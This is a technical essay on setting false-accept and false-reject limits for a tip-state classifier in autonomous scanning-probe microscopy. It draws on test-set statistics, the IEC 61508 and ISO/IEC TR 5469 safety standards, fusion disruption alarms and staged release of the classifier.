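5. Divide that number by the number of decisions, and convert the result into a false-accept rate and a false-reject rate.

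If 1% of repairs leave a bad tip, a run with 117 repairs, like DeepSPM's, has about 1.2 failed repairs on average, and 69% of such runs have at least one. A laboratory that can tolerate only one failed repair in ten runs needs a failure rate below 0.09% per repair.

The conversion in the last step has to include how often conditioning works, because bad endings become more common when good tips are rare. Let $w$ be the tolerable share of bad endings, $p$ the chance that one attempt produces a good tip, and $s$ the classifier's recall. Rearranging the earlier formula for repeated conditioning gives the highest false-accept rate that the loop can afford:

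$$f=\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot s.$$

With the estimates for DeepSPM ($p$ = 19% and $s$ = 88%), limiting bad endings to 1% requires a false-accept rate of about 0.2%. The estimated rate for its classifier was 4.4%, about 20 times higher.

The limit on the false-reject rate is easier to calculate. If a single rejection starts a repair, the number of needless repairs is the number of checks on good tips multiplied by the false-reject rate. If a run includes 1,000 such checks and can tolerate five needless repairs, the rate must be below 0.5%. The two limits also interact, because every needless repair is another chance to finish on a bad tip.

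### Three uses of one microscope

Suppose first that a laboratory collects 16,000 images, as DeepSPM did, will inspect them all afterwards, and can accept having 2% of them (320 images) spoiled by repairs that end badly. Each such repair spoils about 13 images before the next repair begins, so about 24 repairs, or one in five, can end badly. That allows a false-accept rate of about 5%, which DeepSPM's classifier meets. False rejects hardly matter here, because DeepSPM's roughly 16 needless repairs took about 25 minutes out of 86 hours.

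The figure of 13 images assumes independent errors. A single bad tip that the classifier accepts half the time would spoil about 2,000 images, several times the allowance. Even an undemanding survey therefore needs a different kind of tip check every few hundred images.

In the second use, the microscope takes spectra and an optimiser chooses the next experiment from them. A falsely weak peak can steer the optimiser away from a promising region, so suppose the laboratory tolerates only one bad ending in the same 117 repairs. The permitted false-accept rate then falls to 0.18%, or to 0.07% if only one attempt in ten produces a tip fit for spectroscopy and the classifier accepts 70% of those. The neural network in the tin phthalocyanine study accepted about 70% of good spectra, but it also accepted about 6% of bad ones, nearly 90 times the permitted rate. Its false rejects would do less harm,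 since they would lengthen the average repair from 10 attempts to 14.

The third use is building a structure of 100 atoms. Suppose the controller checks the tip before every placement, the tip goes bad five times during the build, and one placement with a bad tip ruins the structure. The classifier has to catch all five changes, and each repair has to end with a good tip. If the laboratory accepts one ruined structure in 100, the false-accept rate must be about 0.03%. If the sample is unique and the acceptable risk is one in 1,000, the rate must be about 0.003%.

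These last figures assume one needless repair per structure, which requires a false-reject rate of about 1%. At DeepSPM's rate of 12%, if one rejection were enough to start a repair, there would be about 12 needless repairs per structure, and the chance of ruining the structure would almost triple.

| Use | What the laboratory tolerates | Highest false-accept rate | False-reject rate assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
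| Images checked later | 320 spoiled images in 16,000 | 5% | 12% |
| Spectra that guide the next choice | One bad ending in 117 repairs | 0.07% to 0.18% | 12% to 30% |
| A structure of 100 atoms | One ruined structure in 100 | 0.03% | 1% |
| The same work on a unique sample | One ruined sample in 1,000 | 0.003% | 1% |

The tolerances are invented, and a laboratory would choose its own. But the permitted false-accept rate falls by a factor of more than 1,500 from the first row to the last, and reasonable changes to the assumptions would not eliminate that difference. Most of it comes from the number of wrong outcomes that is acceptable in each use: about 24 per run in the survey, one in the spectroscopy, and 0.01 or 0.001 in the building work. Building involves far fewer repairs, which partly offsets its stricter limit.

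The rates apply to the complete check, which may combine several tests, and not necessarily to one network.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that a classifier accepts a share $f$ of bad tips. The chance that it accepts none of them in $n$ independent tests is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $f$ gives

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A laboratory that sees no false accepts in $n$ tests on bad tips can say with 95% confidence that the true false-accept rate is below about $3/n$. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs to test about 3,000 bad tips with no false accepts. It needs about 4,700 if the classifier accepts one of them, and about 6,300 if it accepts two. Good tips don't count towards these totals, because a classifier can't falsely accept them.

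The survey in the first row would need only about 60 bad tips, the atom-by-atom structure about 10,000, and the unique sample about 100,000. At DeepSPM's pace, imaging 100,000 tips would take 22 days, not counting the time to damage each one.

A classifier's true false-accept rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, the classifier has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a false accept. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.0035%.

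Many published test sets contain a few hundred images. Barker and colleagues tested their classifiers on 174 images of one silicon surface and 259 of another, of which about 120 and 180 showed bad tips. A perfect score would have shown only that the false-accept rate was below 2.5% on the first surface and 1.7% on the second. On the smaller set, their template method made about one false accept, just few enough to show a rate below 5%. Their neural network made about four, too many to show that its rate was below 5%.

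Krull and colleagues used a larger test set of about 1,820 images, 24% of their 7,589. About 1,370 of these showed bad tips. If the classifier had rejected all of them, the upper bound on the rate at which it accepts bad tips would have been 0.2%. That is nearly low enough for the easier version of the spectroscopy run, but about seven times too high for the structure. The classifier actually accepted roughly 60 of the bad tips.

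The rule also assumes independent tests, and images of the same tip are not independent. Suppose that a laboratory collects 3,000 images by taking 50 from each of 60 bad tips. If the classifier's errors on images of the same tip have a correlation of $\rho$, the set is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3000}{1+49\rho}$$

independent images. A correlation of 0.1 leaves about 510, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 120. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same tip, the 3,000 images are worth only 60. Even then, the set may leave out whole kinds of fault. If one bad tip in 100 has a shape that the classifier always accepts, 60 randomly chosen bad tips have a 55% chance of including none of that kind.

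Krull and colleagues split their images at random, so images of one tip could appear in both the training and test sets. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter design for robotic laboratories, which keeps each experimental batch together when dividing the data and calculates uncertainty using batches rather than single measurements as the unit. For a microscope, the equivalent of a batch would be all the images taken between one conditioning action and the next, or perhaps during the whole repair.

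Combining two checks doesn't avoid the need for a large test. Suppose each check accepts 2% of bad tips, so together they accept 0.04% if their errors are independent. Testing the pair directly takes about 7,500 bad tips. Testing the second check only on bad tips that passed the first would take 150 of them, but finding those 150 also takes about 7,500 bad tips, because the first check accepts only one in 50. A physical reason to expect independent errors, such as one check measuring shape and the other electron states, can support a smaller test but can't fully replace testing.

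### Matching an operator or beating the cost of one

Some laboratories may prefer a simpler rule that lets a classifier work alone once it does as well as a skilled operator. The rule is appealing because the laboratory already trusts the operator. The standard also looks within reach, since operators who relabeled the same data in the silicon tests matched their earlier labels only about 92% to 95% of the time.

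Showing that a classifier is about as accurate as an operator requires a large test. If both are 95% accurate, the test needs about 5,900 images for each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the classifier is no more than one percentage point worse. Testing both on the same images reduces this number if they tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ask experimenters to set such margins before seeing the results, and to claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside them. Otherwise, experimenters could run a small test, find no significant difference, and mistake that for proof that there is none.

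A fair comparison between a classifier and an operator covers complete runs and lets the operator use every test normally available. The two can be equally accurate on each image and still get different results over a run. An operator who doubts an image can take a spectrum, try another area or ask a colleague, and usually stops work at night. A program with the same error rate per image may make several times as many decisions before anyone looks at the results.

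Another standard is whether the extra losses from running unattended cost less than the supervision it saves. Supervising DeepSPM's run continuously would have taken someone 86 hours. The estimated 20 bad endings spoiled about 260 images, or less than an hour and a half of scanning. For an image survey, supervision would have been a poor use of a microscopist's time even if it had prevented every bad ending.

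The same calculation allows less risk when the sample is valuable. If a sample took 500 hours to prepare and supervising the experiment takes ten, unattended operation breaks even at a 2% risk of losing the sample. A laboratory might accept that risk for a sample it can make again. If the sample can't be replaced, 500 hours understates the loss, and perhaps no saving in working hours would justify the risk. The economic standard also counts only losses that somebody discovers. If a bad spectrum leads to a false conclusion, other groups may lose months of work that the laboratory never counts.

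The operator's performance is a useful minimum for the classifier, and the cost of supervision helps to decide whether automation is worthwhile. The required reliability must still be calculated from the outcomes the experiment can tolerate, because a loop can meet both of these criteria and still fail too often.

### What functional-safety standards require

Industry has long experience with fixed failure rates. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, applies to functions such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SIL), which Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*. Engineers estimate the risk, then choose the level that would reduce it to an acceptable size.

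| Level | Chance of failure per demand, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A tip classifier makes decisions every few seconds, so the hourly column applies. The weakest level, SIL 1, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. One bad ending in an 86-hour run is about 1,200 times that rate. If building on a unique sample takes ten hours, a one-in-1,000 risk of ruining it is still ten times the hourly rate that SIL 1 allows.

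This doesn't make such a classifier unacceptable. A bad tip rarely endangers anyone, and the levels apply to safety functions. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* also allows laboratories and companies to use the standard for systems that protect equipment or a product, but it excludes a single system that can meet the tolerable risk alone and needs less reliability than SIL 1. On these figures, all three uses of the microscope fall below SIL 1.

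The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and, according to Lundteigen, does not permit artificial intelligence. The standard calls for a correct specification, reviewable code and predictable behaviour. A trained network is specified only implicitly by its training data, and nobody can review its weights like ordinary code. Engineers had similar doubts in the 1980s about replacing electrical relays with programmable controllers, because software seemed harder to verify and easier to change. The first edition of the standard followed in 1998, and certified programmable controllers are now routine.

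A third edition of IEC 61508 is in development. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, but Genorma's catalogue record, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, still lists that part as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope divides software into technology classes and covers class I, but it covers class II only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

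ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divides AI into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review using existing safety standards. Class II AI needs additional design and testing methods, and class III AI had no adequate methods when the report came out. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III.

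TR 5469 also grades systems by what the AI does. At level A1, the AI can make automatic decisions within a safety function. At level D, it has no influence on the safety function, because the designers have separated the two. A microscope laboratory can use this kind of separation. If fixed electronic limits on voltage and tip height protect people and equipment whatever the classifier decides, the laboratory can base its safety case on those limits and choose acceptable error rates for the classifier according to what the experiment needs.

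TR 5469 supports the approach to testing taken here. It states that better accuracy suggests better quality but isn't generally enough to ensure safety, and that the size of a test set should follow from the target failure rate and the desired confidence. It names several general principles for accepting risk but sets no universal target. One principle, ALARP, means reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Another, GAMAB, resembles the operator standard and requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

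ISO/IEC TS 22440 will turn this guidance into requirements. Its first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools for developing either, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* lists the third part, which contains worked examples, as still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

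None of the laboratories or standards discussed here gives a threshold for accepting a classifier of an instrument's state. The 0.9 in DeepSPM and the 0.92 in Barker and colleagues' template method are thresholds for accepting a single image, not for letting a classifier run unsupervised. The closest equivalent is the "typically hundreds" of successful operations in *Safe-SDL*, which applies to whole laboratory systems.

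### Disruption alarms in fusion research

Fusion laboratories have thought harder than most about automatic classifiers that trigger protective action. A tokamak confines hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. In a disruption, the plasma escapes control within milliseconds and releases its energy into the walls. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where 3% to 4% of routine shots ended in disruptions. It also cites Maris and colleagues, who found that even moderate disruption rates could make fusion electricity too expensive. Like the five steps, their argument starts with the cost of failures and derives how many are tolerable.

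The clearest numerical targets in this field are deadlines. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) counts an alarm at JET only if it comes at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption, the minimum time for protective action there. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) uses 40 milliseconds, a benchmark setting for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. It also tests deadlines of 10, 100 and 300 milliseconds, because protective actions differ in how much warning they need.

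This work uses detection and false-alarm rates mainly to compare predictors, not to set minimum requirements for them. APODIS, a disruption predictor at JET, had a success rate of 85.38% and a false-alarm rate of 2.46%. If 35 of every 1,000 shots disrupted, it would catch about 30 of them and miss five, and about 24 of its 54 alarms would be false. Those error rates may be acceptable on a research machine, where a false alarm means losing one shot. In a power plant, where one disruption could permanently damage the walls or magnets, five misses in 1,000 shots could be far too many.

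An alarm can be correct but come too late. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) describes a disruption predictor that learned from scratch on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. Its alarms came too late in 12.35% of cases. The predictor could recognise the warning signs in those cases, but they lasted less than the 20 milliseconds that the gas-injection system needed. The paper therefore recommends faster gas injection. A microscope rarely has to react in milliseconds, but its classifications can also come too late. If a tip changes halfway through an atom placement, a correct classification of the next image comes too late, and the remedy is a faster signal or a slower placement.

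How an error is defined can also change a classifier's score. In *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025), combining a neural network with other detection rules reduced missed alarms to zero but left the false-alarm rate unchanged. Some false alarms occurred close to real instabilities that didn't end in a disruption. Counting these alarms as correct lowered the false-alarm rate and raised the success rate significantly. The new definition may well be more sensible, since an operator might want to know about an instability. But a laboratory that chooses between definitions after seeing the results can make almost any classifier look better. For a tip classifier, the laboratory should decide before the test whether a slightly double tip counts as bad.

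The same study mentions requiring an alarm to persist for a set time before it triggers action. This reduces false alarms but may increase missed events, the same trade-off as in DeepSPM's ten-image rule. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction* evaluates the risk score separately from the alarm rule, because a good score can still fail with a poor rule, and changing the rule is usually quicker than retraining the network.

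### Releasing a classifier in steps

A laboratory can begin by running the classifier alongside an operator. The software records its classification of every image, but only the operator's decisions reach the controller. When the two disagree, a physical test of the tip can show which classification was right. A random sample of the images on which they agree needs the same test, because both may be wrong.

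At DeepSPM's repair odds, each repair exposes the classifier to about four bad tips before a good one appears. If the classifier caught every bad tip in 117 repairs, and the tips counted as independent, those roughly 460 bad tips would be enough to show a false-accept rate below 0.7%. Testing it on 3,000 bad tips would take about 750 repairs.

Silent running can't show how errors would spread. If the classifier accepts a bad tip, the operator repairs it anyway, so the record contains the error but not the hours of bad data that might have followed. Testing in a closed loop can also change which model looks best. In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, Zhang (2026) ranked several kinds of model for droplet design on randomly split data, and the ranking did not predict which would do best in a simulated closed loop.

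The next step is to damage tips on purpose and see whether the loop recognises and repairs them. This produces bad tips quickly and can include faults that rarely occur in normal work. After each repair, Krull and colleagues applied up to five random pulses or dips until the classifier's probability of a good tip fell below 0.1. The same classifier judged both the damage and the repair. If it mistook a damaged tip for a good one, the tip received more damage until the classifier rated it bad, so the test left out the cases that cause false accepts.

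An independent test, such as an image of a single atom or a spectrum of clean gold, has to confirm the damage. The test set should include slightly double tips and tips that image well but give poor spectra, as well as obviously damaged ones. It should also include a few faults that conditioning can't repair, such as a bent wire, to check that the loop stops. Zhang and colleagues propose similar fault tests for laboratory robots, with slipping grippers, displaced containers, lost communication and overheating. They want the results to include missed faults, false alarms and failed runs. Their benchmark is still a proposal, so there are no results yet to suggest a realistic pass mark.

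If the classifier passes, it can control work that the laboratory can repeat, while people audit every repair ending and a random sample of the data. Three hundred audited endings without a bad tip show that the rate of bad endings is below 1%, and collecting them takes about nine days at DeepSPM's pace. The "hundreds" of operations in *Safe-SDL* are therefore reasonable evidence for a survey, but there could still be about one bad ending in every run of 117 repairs. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take three months of continuous operation.

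For the most delicate work, successes accumulate too slowly to show that a classifier is reliable enough to run unsupervised. A laboratory that builds one structure a week would need almost six years without a failure to show that fewer than 1% are ruined. Its argument for unsupervised operation has to combine evidence from damaged tips, separate tests of each check and limits on irreversible actions, and some of it will still rest on judgement. If the argument isn't convincing, a person should approve each irreversible step.

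A laboratory can continue the trial after one bad outcome during the audits, but it can't simply restart the count. Under *Safe-SDL*, closer supervision continues until people have found the cause and checked the correction. If the correction changes the classifier, the earlier successes don't count toward the new classifier's record. If the classifier stays the same, the failure remains in its record and the laboratory must run more tests.

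Changes in the instrument also weaken the evidence. When Zhang applied a droplet-design model to results from other publications, its average error rose from 5.3% to 11.0%. A new surface, tip material, scan setting or threshold could have a similar effect on a tip classifier, as could retraining. Lundteigen notes that in industrial safety systems, even changing a set value or fitting a sensor with a different range may mean going back to the original risk analysis. The new edition of IEC 61508 revises its guidance on evidence from past use, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

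A laboratory doesn't need to repeat every test after every small change. If the classifier rejected all of sixty independent bad tips, that would show that its false-accept rate is still below 5%, which is enough to resume a survey and to rule out a gross failure. Spectroscopy and atom placement would need either the full test again or a good reason to think that the change doesn't affect the classifier. Fitting another tip of the same material is routine if the original test covered many such tips, but switching to a new surface isn't, because the classifier judges the tip only by how that surface looks.

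If software keeps learning during a run, the version in use soon differs from the one that was tested. For AI that can affect a safety function, TR 5469 allows learning only before operation. DeepSPM's tip classifier stayed fixed, but the network that chose its repairs kept learning, and Krull and colleagues considered this essential for doing better than random choice. As that network changes, the chance that a repair works and the share of bad endings change too. A laboratory could let the network learn between runs, freeze it during each run, and test a sample of its repairs before releasing the new version. It would lose some of the benefit of continuous learning, but it would know which version its test results apply to.
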